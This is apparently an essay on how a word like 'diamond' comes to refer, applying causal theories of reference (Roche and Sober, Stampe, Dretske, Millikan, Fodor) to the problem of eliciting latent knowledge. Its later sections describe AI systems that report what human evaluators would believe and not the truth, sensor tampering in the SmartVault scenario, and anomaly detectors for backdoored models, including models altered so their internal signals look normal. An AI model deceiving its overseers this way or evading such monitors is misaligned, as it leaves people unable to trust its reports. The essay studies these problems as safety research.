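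Roche and Sober set a low bar. A theory "can handle" the disjunction problem if it gives the right answer for at least one possible set of probabilities. In the disjunction problem, A and B exclude each other, each sometimes accompanies the belief, and the theory must imply that the belief is about A, not B or A-or-B. To handle distality, a theory must identify the middle link of a causal chain as what the belief is about, rather than a more distant or a nearer link, again for at least one set of probabilities. Each link makes the next more likely and screens off the ones before it, as the look did above. Roche and Sober regard passing as only a "minor victory", since the probabilities that make it possible might never occur. Failing is much more serious, because it means that no possible set of probabilities gives the right answer.

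The table lists their seven basic theories, reworded for "diamond". The last column applies each theory to the stone log, using the log's frequencies as probabilities. The fifteen candidates are the four kinds of stone and every disjunction of them.

| The word refers to whatever … | Can handle disjunction | Can handle distality | Result in the stone log |
|---|---|---|---|
| is certain to be there when people use the word | no | no | any of the four kinds |
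| is certain to draw the word | yes | no | nothing |
| is likelier than usual to be there when people use the word | yes | no | seven candidates at once |
| is likeliest to be there when people use the word | no | yes | any of the four kinds |
| is likeliest to draw the word | yes | no | diamond |
| gains most in probability when people use the word | yes | no | diamond or moissanite |
| adds most to the probability of the word | yes | no | diamond |

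"Likeliest to be there" is the majority rule without its ban on disjunctions, and "likeliest to draw the word" is the best-trigger rule. Roche and Sober count the final entry as a separate theory, but it always agrees with the best-trigger rule because it subtracts the same number, the overall probability of the word, from every candidate's success rate, which leaves their order unchanged. So there are six distinct theories here, which doesn't affect any of the results.

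If B sometimes accompanies the word, A can't be certain to be there, so the theory that demands certainty can't choose A. The majority rule fails because the share of A-or-B is the share of A plus the share of B, so A can never have the larger share. Roche and Sober give one example in which all the other theories choose A. In it, people always use the word for A, but only 33% of the time for A-or-B and 15% of the time for B. A theory that chooses A in this example can still choose the disjunction elsewhere. In the stone log, "gains most in probability" chooses diamond-or-moissanite, whose probability rises from 56% to 92.5% when someone uses the word, while diamond's rises from 50% to 83.9%.

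On distality, the weighted average above defeats every theory that compares how strongly candidates draw the word. It also defeats the theory that requires a candidate to be certain to draw it, since the average always falls short of 100%. The theory that accepts whatever is likelier than usual fails because every link in the chain qualifies. A link can be certain to be there only if the nearer link is too, so demanding certainty won't exclude the look. For "gains most in probability", the following equation settles the matter:

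P(diamond | word) − P(diamond) = [P(diamond | look) − P(diamond | no look)] × [P(look | word) − P(look)].

The left side is how much the diamond gains, and the last bracket is how much the look gains. The bracket between them is less than 1 unless looks and diamonds coincide perfectly, so in every other case the diamond gains less.

Only the majority rule can select the object over its appearance. In Roche and Sober's example, the middle link in the causal chain has a 67.6% chance of being there when the belief occurs, compared with 63.7% for the more distant link and 63.2% for the nearer one. The same could happen with diamonds. A diamond may glitter on one occasion and pass a thermal probe on another, so no single appearance need accompany as many uses of the word as diamonds do. But the disjunction of these appearances, glitter-or-passing-the-probe, might accompany more uses of the word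 than diamonds do.

Roche and Sober proved that combining the seven theories doesn't help, even though some handle disjunction and one handles distality. Joining two or more of them by "and" gives 120 combinations, joining them by "or" gives another 120, and all 240 fail. With "and", the right referent must pass every theory's test. Any combination that includes the majority rule excludes diamond in favour of a disjunction. The tests based on success rate, on always drawing the word and on gain in probability all exclude diamond in favour of its look. The only combination left is "certain to be there" and "likelier than usual", which fails because diamond is never certain to be there once look-alikes have drawn the word. With "or", a wrong referent needs to pass only one test. The majority rule admits the disjunction, while the tests based on comparison or on "likelier than usual" admit the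 look. In the only remaining combination, "certain to be there or certain to draw the word", diamond can qualify only by being certain to be there, and then the look qualifies as well.

Roche and Sober tried several solutions, including replacing probabilities with the correlation coefficient or with mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. Neither replacement helps, because both measures favour the nearer link.

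They did find one exception. It gives each candidate the score P(candidate | word)² − P(candidate)², and there are probabilities for which it solves the disjunction problem and others for which it solves the distality problem. They don't endorse it. Nobody has a reason to square the probabilities, as opposed to cubing them, say. It also fails whenever both A and B make the word more likely than it would otherwise be, which is what we'd expect of a good look-alike. If a and b are the probabilities of A and B given the word, and p and q are their ordinary probabilities, the score for A-or-B is

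(a + b)² − (p + q)² = (a² − p²) + (b² − q²) + 2(ab − pq).

The first two terms on the right are the scores of A and B. All three terms are positive when the word makes both kinds more likely, so the disjunction scores higher than either kind alone. In the stone log, people apply the word to both diamond and moissanite more often than to the average stone, so diamond scores 0.454 and diamond-or-moissanite scores 0.541.

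Roche and Sober find the exception somewhat encouraging because it shows that no general proof rules out every theory of this kind. They compare the project to a research programme in biology that nobody should abandon over a few unsolved problems. Somebody who has to choose a referent now has less reason for encouragement, because collecting more applications of "diamond" and measuring their frequencies more accurately won't by itself separate the stone from the look-alike and from the look.

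### How much depends on natural kinds

Rupert's theory isn't strictly one of Roche and Sober's seven, because it limits the candidates to natural kinds. That rules out diamond-or-moissanite, brilliant-cut diamond and the class of stones that pass somebody's test. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests the same reply to the distality problem, that sensory images of dogs are not a natural kind, and adds that it may be the only reply available to Rupert. Without the candidates that aren't natural kinds, diamond wins in the stone log under the best-trigger rule, but under the majority rule it still loses to crystal, which is also a natural kind.

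The restriction to natural kinds also gives no answer for some words the owners want to ask about, such as "vault", "pedestal" and "robbery", which don't name natural kinds. A strict ban on disjunctions gives the wrong result for "jade", which covers two different minerals. And moissanite, which beat diamond outside the laboratory, remains a candidate, since silicon carbide is as natural a kind as diamond.

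Natural kinds also overlap. The same stone is a diamond, a form of carbon and a crystal. Gemmologists divide diamonds into types by the nitrogen and boron they contain, and people might apply the word more reliably to one of these types than to diamonds in general. So considering only natural kinds and counting only correct applications still doesn't determine which of a stone's kinds the word refers to.

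Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as". *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms* (Reinikainen, 2024) quotes its classic statement by Devitt and Kim Sterelny. A sample animal is an echidna, but it's also a monotreme (an egg-laying mammal), a mammal and a vertebrate. Did the speaker name it as an echidna or as one of the others? Pointing at more echidnas won't settle this, since they are all mammals too.

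Devitt and Sterelny considered the view that a namer must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". Yang defends this with the case of a man who passes a dark shape outside his neighbour's house every day and names it, thinking it is a cat when it is actually a flowerpot. Yang thinks the name refers to nothing, because the man was wrong about what sort of thing he was naming. On this view, the people who introduced "diamond" would need only to have thought of it as a kind of mineral. That would rule out "crystal" and "brilliant-cut stone" as meanings and leave the chemistry to be discovered.

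Reinikainen raises two objections. First, if cats turned out to be demons, Kripke and Putnam would conclude that cats exist but aren't animals, so a mistake about the general category doesn't always make a word empty. Second, the view leads to a regress. If people need the concept of an animal species before they can name cats, they must have acquired that concept somehow, presumably with the help of a still more general one. Children seem to go the other way, since they learn "dog" before "animal". Jutronić (2019), in *The Qua Problem and the Proposed Solutions*, points out a further difficulty for anyone who wants causes to explain meaning. The namer's thought of an animal is already about something, and the theory was supposed to explain how a thought can be about something.

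Several philosophers have tried to do without the thought. Sterelny suggested in 1983 that the namer must be able to recognise members of the kind reliably. Richard Miller replied in 1992 that the ability to recognise kangaroos is also an ability to recognise hopping marsupials, tourist attractions and sources of food. He proposed that the animal must give the namer this ability by virtue of being a kangaroo. Jutronić objects that the namer meets a kangaroo and a marsupial in the same animal, so the proposal assumes the distinction it should explain. Devitt later wondered whether the problem belonged more to psychology than to philosophy.

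Reinikainen's own solution seems more promising for diamonds. Reinikainen argues that a name refers to the property that explains most of a thing's other properties, even if the namer doesn't know what that property is. For example, a cat's genes and ancestry explain why it has whiskers and why it hunts, but its whiskers don't explain its genes, and being a mammal doesn't explain most of its particular features.

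Applied to a diamond, this gives the right answer wherever the counting rules failed. The carbon lattice explains the stone's hardness, how it conducts heat and how it bends light. Being a crystal doesn't explain the particular values of these properties. Having a brilliant cut explains some of the sparkle but none of the hardness. The stone's appearance is an effect of the lattice, so it can't explain the rest. In a machine's world model, this would mean looking for the variable that explains the others, which requires a model that represents more than appearances.

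But Reinikainen's argument only determines which of a stone's kinds a grounding picks out. When a customer misidentifies a moissanite, the property that explains the most about the stone is its silicon carbide structure, so that grounding ties "diamond" to silicon carbide. We still need a way to combine the groundings, and a simple vote brings back the earlier problem. With 100 diamonds and 1,850 zirconias, 98 groundings tie the word to the carbon lattice and 185 tie it to zirconium oxide.

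## The normal-conditions repair

Counting groundings gives a customer's guess the same weight as a gemmologist's verdict. This seems wrong, because we can explain why the guesses were mistaken. People judged stones by eye, or trusted an instrument that moissanite can fool. The normal-conditions repair excludes these cases. On this view, a word refers to whatever prompts people to apply it when conditions are right, and anything that prompts it only in poor conditions is a source of error.

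The repair works well on the stone log. The laboratory made no mistakes about its 200 stones, so if only its examinations count, "diamond" refers to diamond, and the 94 applications to look-alikes elsewhere are errors. Flooding the market with zirconia wouldn't change this, because the laboratory would reject the extra zirconias too. But anyone who defends the repair has to explain what makes the laboratory's conditions the right ones.

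### What makes conditions normal

Dennis Stampe, Dretske's colleague at Wisconsin, introduced the idea in 1977 under the name "fidelity conditions". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with tree rings. A tree normally adds one ring a year, so twelve rings mean that the tree lived for twelve years. In a terrible season it may not add a ring, so the count will be wrong. The rings still represent the tree's age, because their number would match it in normal weather.

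Suppose a shop sells a cubic zirconia as a diamond, and the customer, judging by eye, calls it one. On Stampe's approach, we list the conditions a reliable examination needs, such as good light, suitable instruments and no one trying to deceive the examiner, and ask what would prompt the word under them. In the log, only diamonds prompted it under those conditions. So "diamond" refers to diamond, and the customer is wrong, because the zirconia prompted the word only when the conditions failed.

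Dretske's learning period is another way to pick out good conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why he needed it. For Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability that it is so is 1. A state that always met this standard could never be wrong. Dretske therefore required states to meet it only at the end of the learning period, so they can be wrong afterwards.

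In the laboratory, all 100 stones that people called diamonds were diamonds. In shops and homes, 390 of 484 were, or about 81%. So only the laboratory meets Dretske's standard, and an apprentice who trained there would be wrong to call a shop's zirconia a diamond.

Other philosophers define "normal" by function. The height of the mercury in a thermometer depends on air pressure as well as temperature, so whether the tube measures temperature or pressure depends on what it is for. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander used natural selection to explain functions that nobody designed. Suppose some rabbits have neurons that fire when a dog is near and make the rabbit freeze. These rabbits survive more often and pass the neurons on, so the neurons' function is to register dogs. Normal conditions are those in which a mechanism does what it was selected for, and they may be rare. For example, the function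 of a sperm cell's tail is to get the cell to an egg, though most sperm cells never reach one.

People copy words from one another rather than inheriting them, and they keep the ones that serve them. The word "diamond" survived partly because toolmakers who ordered diamonds got stones that cut rock, and buyers of jewellery got stones that stayed unscratched for decades. Selling zirconia as diamond doesn't help to explain the word's survival, since toolmakers would have stopped relying on the word if ordering diamonds had usually got them zirconia. On this account, the word's function is to inform people about diamonds, and it fails in that function when a shop sells a zirconia as a diamond.

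Neander's work on frogs suggests a different verdict. A frog snaps at anything small, dark and moving, including a pellet flicked past it. Millikan held that the frog's visual state represents food, because food made snapping worthwhile. Neander held that it represents something small, dark and moving, because the frog's visual system responds to those features. By analogy, the state behind a customer's judgement would represent a clear, glittering stone, and a zirconia would fit it.

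In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argued that an internal state can acquire a function through learning within a single lifetime. Suppose an apprentice has an internal state that occurs when diamonds are in view. The apprentice is praised for sorting stones correctly, and because the state occurs with diamonds, learning gives it control over what the apprentice says and does. From then on, the state's function is to indicate diamonds. When a zirconia sold as a diamond triggers the state, the state has failed to perform its function and the apprentice is mistaken.

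Fodor doubted that selection could separate a kind from its look-alikes. Rabbits that freeze at anything resembling a dog survive just as well as rabbits that freeze at dogs. Millikan and Neander replied that only the dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why freezing helped. Nicholas Agar answered that the best explanation would then mention predators with certain features, not dogs as such. The same objection could apply to "diamond". Toolmakers needed hardness, and jewellery buyers wanted sparkle and prestige. Moissanite is nearly as hard as diamond, it sparkles, and it carries the same prestige as long as nobody finds out. So hard, sparkling stones that impress people might explain why the word stayed in use.

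Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language model training is selective enough to satisfy function-based theories. If they are right, we could ask what training selected a network's variables for. But in any set of cases where people judge correctly, a variable that tracked diamonds would earn the same reward as one that tracked whatever people would call a diamond.

### Fodor's objections

In a 1984 paper, Fodor asked how anyone could specify normal conditions without relying on what the word means. Normal conditions can't be just the most common ones, because four-fifths of the examinations in the log took place in shops and homes. We also can't define them as the conditions in which people apply "diamond" correctly, because we would already have to know what the word refers to.

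One possible answer is to choose the conditions in which people can tell the most things apart. Researchers can check this without first deciding what "diamond" means, by giving an examiner the same stones twice, with new labels the second time, and seeing whether the examiner sorts them into the same piles. The laboratory consistently separates moissanite from diamond, while a jeweller with only a thermal probe groups them together, so the laboratory's conditions are better by this standard.

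But the laboratory can also separate diamonds that contain nitrogen from those that don't. Gemmologists call both groups "diamond" and call moissanite something else, and their ability to sort stones doesn't explain why. They are following a definition much like the one in the US rule for jewellers. A developer can rely on their decision, but Fodor wanted an explanation of meaning that didn't start from somebody's understanding of a definition.

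It also matters who is looking. The customer might call both stones diamonds even in a laboratory with perfect light. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that someone who takes foxes for dogs even in good conditions may have a concept of the dog family, not of dogs. Similarly, this customer's concept might be diamond-or-moissanite. To avoid that result, the normal conditions have to include an expert examiner, much as Putnam let speakers rely on other people to tell elms from beeches.

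Fodor also asked why the normal conditions don't become part of the meaning. In the laboratory, only diamonds in a laboratory prompted the word. If "diamond" means diamond-examined-in-a-laboratory, that meaning fits all 200 verdicts, but the 390 people who called real diamonds "diamonds" in shops and homes were wrong.

A natural reply is that the laboratory was there for every stone, including the 100 it rejected, so it can't explain why one stone was called a diamond and the next wasn't, while the kind of stone can. I think this is a reasonable way to choose a referent, but it adds a principle about which causes count, and the appeal to normal conditions was supposed to provide that.

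Even if "diamond" means diamond in the laboratory, we still need a reason to think it means the same at the shop counter. Only diamonds prompt the word in good conditions, but look-alikes also prompt it in poor conditions. Fodor asked why we shouldn't say that the word has one meaning in good conditions and a broader one in poor conditions. That would make all 484 applications in shops and homes in the log correct.

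I think a customer intends to use a public word such as "diamond" as the laboratory does. People pay for laboratory reports because they want to know whether the stone is what they have been calling it. But this explains the word's meaning by people's intentions, which Fodor also wanted to explain. Function-based accounts try to avoid appealing to intentions. A thermometer, for example, still has the function of measuring temperature when it gives a false reading.

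Fodor objected to Dretske that learning has no definite end, and the log also shows why this matters. Suppose an apprentice works through the laboratory's stones and the ten moissanites come last. If learning ends after 190 stones, nothing in the lessons has separated diamond from diamond-or-moissanite, but if it ends after 200, the corrections have. The apprentice's word "diamond" would then mean different things depending on whether we counted the last ten stones as part of the training.

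The repair also leaves the distality problem unsolved, because even in the laboratory diamonds prompt the word only through instrument readings. The stones that passed the laboratory's tests are the same 100 stones as the diamonds, so the log gives no reason to prefer one class to the other. The repair also doesn't exclude a question as a cause of the word, since a woman can be asked about the diamond in her drawer at home, and mention it, under normal conditions.

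### Good conditions go out of date

In 1990, a list of the normal conditions for identifying diamonds would probably have included using a thermal probe, which exposed the imitations that jewellers were then likely to meet. Once moissanite reached the market, jewellers using the probe in the same way began to accept stones that weren't diamonds. The only change in their conditions was in the stones that people might bring in.

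So a list of conditions isn't enough. We would also have to require that no look-alikes in circulation can pass the test, but we can't say which stones are look-alikes until we know what the word refers to. We might instead require a test that no look-alike could ever pass, but then the probe never met the requirement, even when it made no mistakes. Today's laboratories might not meet it either, since somebody may one day grow a look-alike that passes their tests.

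Without such a requirement, the word's reference depends on the date. In 1990, diamonds and stones that passed a thermal probe were in practice the same stones, so we couldn't have used the approved conditions to determine which of the two classes "diamond" referred to. Most of us would say that it referred to diamond all along and that the probe was fallible. That judgement relies on treating later tests as corrections of earlier ones, as people do when they stop calling a stone a diamond after a better test.

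### Training only on easy questions

A developer can apply the same repair to a translator by training it only on cases where people are reliable. Christiano and colleagues considered this their baseline strategy. They suggest having a weak AI operate the SmartVault, so that people can follow everything it does. It might sometimes tamper with a sensor, but only in ways people would easily notice. The translator learns to answer questions about these scenes, which people can answer confidently. The hope is that it will also answer honestly when a stronger system carries out plans that nobody can follow.

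Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is the human simulator, which scores as well as the direct translator in scenes where people make no mistakes. They observe that the simulator is in some sense the *correct* model of the training data, since people looking at videos produced the labels.

Leaving out the errors creates a similar difficulty about reference. Suppose the developer builds a trusted set from the laboratory's examinations, but the laboratory has never received a moissanite. A trusted set contains only cases that the developer is confident people judged correctly, and this one has 190 stones. The table shows how many verdicts each candidate referent fits. A candidate fits a verdict if it includes a stone that the examiner called a diamond, or excludes one that the examiner didn't.

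| Candidate referent | Laboratory, all 200 stones | Laboratory without moissanite, 190 stones | Shops and homes, 800 stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 200 | 190 | 696 |
| Diamond or moissanite | 190 | 190 | 746 |
| Any of the four kinds | 100 | 100 | 484 |
| Diamond examined in a laboratory | 200 | 190 | 316 |

Without the ten moissanites, the trusted set would still contain no mistakes, but "diamond" and "diamond or moissanite" would fit it equally well. Adding the examinations from shops and homes would make things worse, because "diamond or moissanite" fits those better. The ten moissanites help because the laboratory correctly identified stones that people elsewhere would have misidentified.

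The easiest way for a developer to get reliable labels is to avoid convincing look-alikes, but those are the cases that would teach the translator what doesn't count as a diamond. The developer can include a look-alike with the right label only if somebody already knows how to recognise it, so the trusted set can't exclude one that nobody has discovered.

The last row of the table is less worrying in practice. Christiano and colleagues mention a translator that always answers correctly, except in 2022, when it says "banana". They expect ordinary regularisation, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to rule it out. Regularisation might well rule out "diamond examined in a laboratory" too. But it may not rule out "clear stone that conducts heat well", which is quite a simple description and includes moissanite.

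Christiano and colleagues also tried to restore the missing contrast between what happened and what the watchers believed. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the watchers, and then labels what happened. In our example, this person would swap in a moissanite and record that the diamond was gone. A translator that imitated the watchers would get some of these answers wrong.

However, another bad translator could pass. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person might think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while a watcher checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A translator that simulated a more diligent watcher, one who checks all hundred, would answer every training question correctly, but it would fail when an AI exploited something that no person would think of. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data isn't enough, and that training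 must also somehow favour the direct translator.

### Perfect feedback and its limits

To prove that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty, Friedl and colleagues describe the environment as a network of variables, including the AI's answer and the reward it receives. The developers can't directly observe some of these variables, called latent variables, so the reward can't depend directly on them. An evaluator makes its best guess at the truth and rewards answers that match that guess. An honest system always reports the value to which it assigns the highest probability.

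One example is a system that judges whether computer code is correct. An engineer correctly labels every program in the training set. The system could learn to predict whether the code works, or what the engineer would say about it. Both goals lead to the same answers throughout training, but to different answers about a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The proof generalises this. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in at least one other situation. Then "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator would conclude" reward exactly the same behaviour in training, and diverge elsewhere. If the training method might return any system that performs optimally in training, it might return the simulator. (Where the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, Friedl and colleagues prove something worse, that every optimal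 system is a simulator.)

The important assumption is that the training method doesn't favour any one system among those that do equally well. Real training methods may do so, since they tend to reach some solutions more easily than others. The theorem shows only that good behaviour in training can't rule out the simulator, not how likely the simulator is. A developer could avoid the conclusion with a good reason to expect training to favour honest systems, or a way to look inside the network. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, to provide feedback.

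They assume that every variable has a name that questions can use, that the AI and its developers share the same set of variables, and that the AI makes no mistakes about what it observes. They acknowledge that this sets ontology mismatch aside, and ask what an honest answer would be to a question about a variable with no counterpart in the AI's world model.

This means the theorem applies even if the developers have already solved the problem of reference. If they haven't, a similar argument works against the translator a second time. Suppose the two goals are instead "report whether there is a diamond" and "report whether there is a diamond or a moissanite". If no moissanite appears in training, both earn full reward, and a method that favors neither might produce either. A translator with the second goal could report its own variables accurately and still report a moissanite to the owners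 as a diamond.

### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

Perhaps the developer doesn't need to choose between the candidates. They could keep the trusted set and have the system raise an alarm whenever a new case differs from it in the way that matters. This is the idea behind the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 proposal from the organisation that published the original work on the SmartVault. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge.)

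The predictor forecasts that a diamond will appear on camera. In the trusted set, it makes this forecast because light bounces off a stable arrangement of atoms on the pedestal, so each frame looks like the last. If a robber swaps the stone between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made something that reflects light in the same way. Under the proposal, the developer finds an explanation, in terms of the predictor's calculations, of why it forecasts a steady image in the trusted cases, then checks whether that explanation still applies in each new case.

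A moissanite could set off the alarm even if the trusted set contained none and therefore fit "diamond" and "diamond or moissanite" equally well. The developer also never has to translate the word "diamond" into the machine's variables.

The method doesn't quite separate diamonds from non-diamonds, though. The Alignment Research Center argues that the usual explanation would fail even if the robber left a replica that was perfect down to the position of each atom. The atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, and here a very large disturbance happened to end with the same arrangement. But such a replica is a diamond, so the alarm shows whether the original stone has stayed put. That suits the vault, but the alarm wouldn't by itself show whether a new delivery consists of diamonds.

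Predictions rarely have a single explanation, so the proposal includes a rule for mixtures. In an invented example, the diamond appears safe in the trusted set for four reasons. In 97% of cases nobody tries to steal it, in 2.6% a lock stops a thief, in 0.3% a guard does, and in 0.1% a thief has tampered with the camera. The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but believes that bad ones account for at most 0.5% of cases. Any set of reasons that covers at least 99.5% of cases could therefore be the complete set of good ones. In a new case, the developer raises the alarm if at least one such set fails to explain why the diamond appears safe.

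The rule raises an alarm when a case depends on a reason that could be left out while the others still covered nearly all cases. Camera tampering sets off the alarm, because the other three reasons cover 99.9% of cases. The guard also sets it off, because the other reasons cover 99.7%. The lock doesn't, because leaving it out would lose 2.6%. This caution produces false alarms, and the problem gets worse when the system invents a defence that never occurred in training. The Alignment Research Center acknowledges that the method may treat a clever new defence with the same suspicion as tampering.

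The Alignment Research Center suggests using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. With only one sensor, it says, this way of pointing at events can't distinguish different parts of the causal path, which is the distality problem. With two, the developer can look for the place where the causes of both readings meet. The diamond's safety explains both readings if nobody steals it or a new defence stops the thief, but not if a thief tampers with the camera and the plate separately. The Alignment Research Center thinks this could work for simple kinds of explanation, but it put the idea aside until it had a better account of what an explanation is. A thief whose single plan covers both sensors is also a common cause of the two readings, so the method has to distinguish such a thief from a diamond.

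### Results on trained networks

Researchers have tested simpler detectors that don't need a full explanation, starting with *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Mallen and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to use a faulty rule when "Bob" did. They recorded signals from inside the model on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the signals on new questions were from that pattern. They gave the detector no examples of Bob and tested whether it could distinguish his hard questions from Alice's.

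In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) noticed that a detector could succeed here by checking whether the prompt contained Alice's name. This is a real instance of Fodor's worry that the normal conditions might become part of the meaning. The detector's criterion for "normal" could include the name that happened to accompany normal cases, just as "diamond" might have meant diamond-examined-in-a-laboratory.

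So they replaced the two names with 16 that behaved like Alice and 16 that behaved like Bob, and tested the detectors on different names and harder questions. Detection usually got worse, often much worse. They measured it by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that could also use the unlabelled test questions averaged 0.94 on the model Mistral 7B but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. On Llama's tasks other than arithmetic, average scores were all below 0.8, and many were close to 0.5. No detector worked on every model and task.

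Later results are stronger, though on a different test. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) measure how well trusted examples account for the model's behaviour on a new input. They make many small random changes to the model's parameters and record how its error changes on the trusted examples and on the new input, treating the model's own answer to the new input as correct. If the errors rise and fall together, the model probably uses the same internal mechanisms for both. Otherwise, the method flags the new input.

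Keenan and colleagues tested this mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. For example, a checkerboard pattern might make an image classifier answer "airplane" whatever the picture shows. Across seven attacks and four sets of images, their method averaged 0.93 on a scale that rewards blocking attacks and penalises lost accuracy on clean images, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, their method's AUROC was at least 0.98 across types of backdoor, including on models that attackers had altered to make their internal signals look normal.

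A planted trigger is a favourable test for anomaly detection, because the attacker gives the model a separate mechanism for producing its answer. A misidentification needn't involve one. When a jeweller's probe accepts a moissanite, it works exactly as it does on a diamond. If a network learned to recognise diamonds by how well they conduct heat, it would misidentify a moissanite through its usual mechanism, and even a perfect anomaly detector would not flag the answer. The method can help only where the system already processes the look-alike differently. A predictor that models the atoms would do so, but a classifier given only what people see might not.

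The Alignment Research Center has meanwhile concentrated on how to find explanations at all. Its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) describes an agenda that has changed considerably in about 15 months, largely because of the "matching sampling principle". *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the same work, describes the principle as a conjecture that one can estimate anything at least as well by analysing a system's structure as by running it on random inputs.

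The centre's *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) demonstrated this for a simple type of network, using a method that beats random sampling by a wide margin. But these networks had random parameters and were untrained. They had learned nothing about diamonds or vaults, so there was no learned "normal reason" to find.

Christiano returned to lead the centre in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he still expects explanations to help developers define training goals by the *causes* of what a system predicts, the idea the vault needs. But he writes that the centre hasn't spent much time on this recently, because finding explanations will probably be the bottleneck. He thinks it less likely than not that explanations of trained networks will be about as easy to find as the behaviour they explain. He gives the centre roughly a 10% chance of achieving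 its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

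## The asymmetric-dependence repair

People call some zirconias "diamond" because zirconia looks like diamond, but hardly anybody calls a diamond "diamond" because it looks like zirconia. Fodor had rejected theories of meaning based on learning periods and normal conditions, and he tried to build one on this difference. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he proposed that look-alikes prompt a word only because the real thing does, whereas the real thing would still prompt it even if look-alikes didn't. He called this relation asymmetric dependence. Lancaster University's notes on Fodor illustrate it with paging someone by name. You can't page someone who has no name, but people can have names without anyone paging them, so paging depends on naming, but naming doesn't depend on paging.

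### Fodor's conditions

Fodor revised the theory in *A Theory of Content* (1990). Mariano, in *Double Disjunctivitis*, lists the conditions from that book. Applied to our example, they say that "diamond" means diamond if:

1. it is a law that diamonds cause uses of "diamond";
2. diamonds have actually caused some of those uses;
3. anything else that causes uses of "diamond" does so only because diamonds do, and diamonds don't depend on it in the same way;
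4. things other than diamonds have actually caused some uses.

The conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary. A word that fails them may still mean something, but the theory doesn't determine what.

Like the laws geologists use, the law in condition 1 holds other things being equal, so the ten diamonds in the stone log that people failed to recognise don't refute it. Requiring a law excludes flukes, such as an apple that once happened to make somebody mention a diamond.

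Condition 2 excludes look-alikes that nobody has met, such as Putnam's XYZ. Moissanite can't be what an eighteenth-century jeweller meant by "diamond" if no moissanite ever prompted the jeweller to use the word. But as Boghossian points out, condition 2 also prevents the theory from explaining how a simple symbol can mean unicorn. Condition 1 alone might explain this, since there could be a law about what unicorns would cause if there were any. With condition 2 added, Fodor has to treat the symbol as a compound of simpler ones. Uslu (2024), in *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory*, finds this acceptable, since nobody could imagine a unicorn without knowing what horses and horns look like.

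Condition 3 is the main part of the repair. It excludes zirconia from the meaning of "diamond", and it also handles the case of the woman whose ring was in a drawer at home. The question about her ring prompted her to say "diamond" only because the word was already tied to diamonds, so the question isn't part of what the word means.

Condition 4 keeps the theory from counting too many things as meaningful. Measles causes spots, but the spots don't mean measles in the way a word does, because a word can be misapplied. Seager argued in *Fodor's Theory of Content* (1993) that the theory still makes everything meaningful and also fails to pick out the right cause.

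The dependence in condition 3 also has to hold at a single time, as Pavlov's dogs show. A trained dog salivates at a bell only because it already salivated at food, yet salivating doesn't mean food. Fodor's dependence concerns the present, so the question is whether the trained dog would stop responding to the bell if food lost its effect today.

Fodor's restriction to present dispositions also handles someone who learned the word from paste alone. Suppose a girl learns "diamond" from her grandmother's glass necklace and sees her first real diamond at twenty. She calls it a diamond because it looks like the necklace. If history counted, real diamonds would prompt her word only because paste had, so her word would mean paste. But if she would keep the word for real diamonds on learning to tell the two apart, then her use of it for paste depends on her use of it for diamonds, whatever order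 she met them in.

Cummins calls this restriction rather ad hoc in *Covariance II*. He thinks the case of Broomhilda, who trained on shrews so that she could catch a mouse, shows that the theory has the explanation backwards. Her symbol responds to shrews only because the tribe needs mice, and it would respond to mice only because she practised on shrews. The dependence runs both ways, so on Fodor's theory the symbol should mean shrew-or-mouse. Cummins holds that it means mouse anyway, which is why we count its response to a shrew as an error. Condition 2 makes this case harder for Fodor, because no mouse has ever prompted Broomhilda's symbol. It raises the same problem for the girl with the necklace until she turns twenty.

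### Breaking the links in a small model

Condition 3 is a claim about what would happen if certain links broke, and a small causal model makes it possible to check. (Fodor himself preferred to talk about laws, and distrusted translations of them into hypothetical situations, though he used such translations when it suited him.)

In the model, a stone's kind affects its appearance, and its appearance affects whether people say "diamond". If somebody runs a test, the result depends on the kind and can overrule the appearance. We assume that appearance fully accounts for the overall rates in the stone log, so 98% of diamonds and 10% of zirconias look like diamonds to whoever examines them, and people call a stone "diamond" exactly when it looks like one. We can then change one part of the model and work out how people would use the word.

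| Change | Diamonds called "diamond" | Zirconias called "diamond" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 10% |
| People adopt a test that all diamonds pass and all zirconias fail | 98% | 0% |
| Zirconias turn visibly yellow | 98% | 0% |
| People stop using the word for stones that look right | 0% | 0% |
| Diamonds change their look overnight | 0% | 10% |
| People adopt the test, but keep the word for stones that look right and fail it | 0% | 10% |

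Fodor's account requires that diamonds would still prompt the word "diamond" if zirconias stopped prompting it, and that zirconias would stop prompting it if diamonds did.

A better test gives Fodor the result he needs when we break the link between zirconias and the word "diamond". People stop calling zirconias diamonds, but they still apply the word to 98% of diamonds. When we break the link between diamonds and the word, the result depends on how we break it. If people stop using the word for stones that look like diamonds, they stop using it for zirconias too. If diamonds instead change their look overnight, 10% of zirconias still look the way diamonds used to, and people go on calling them diamonds.

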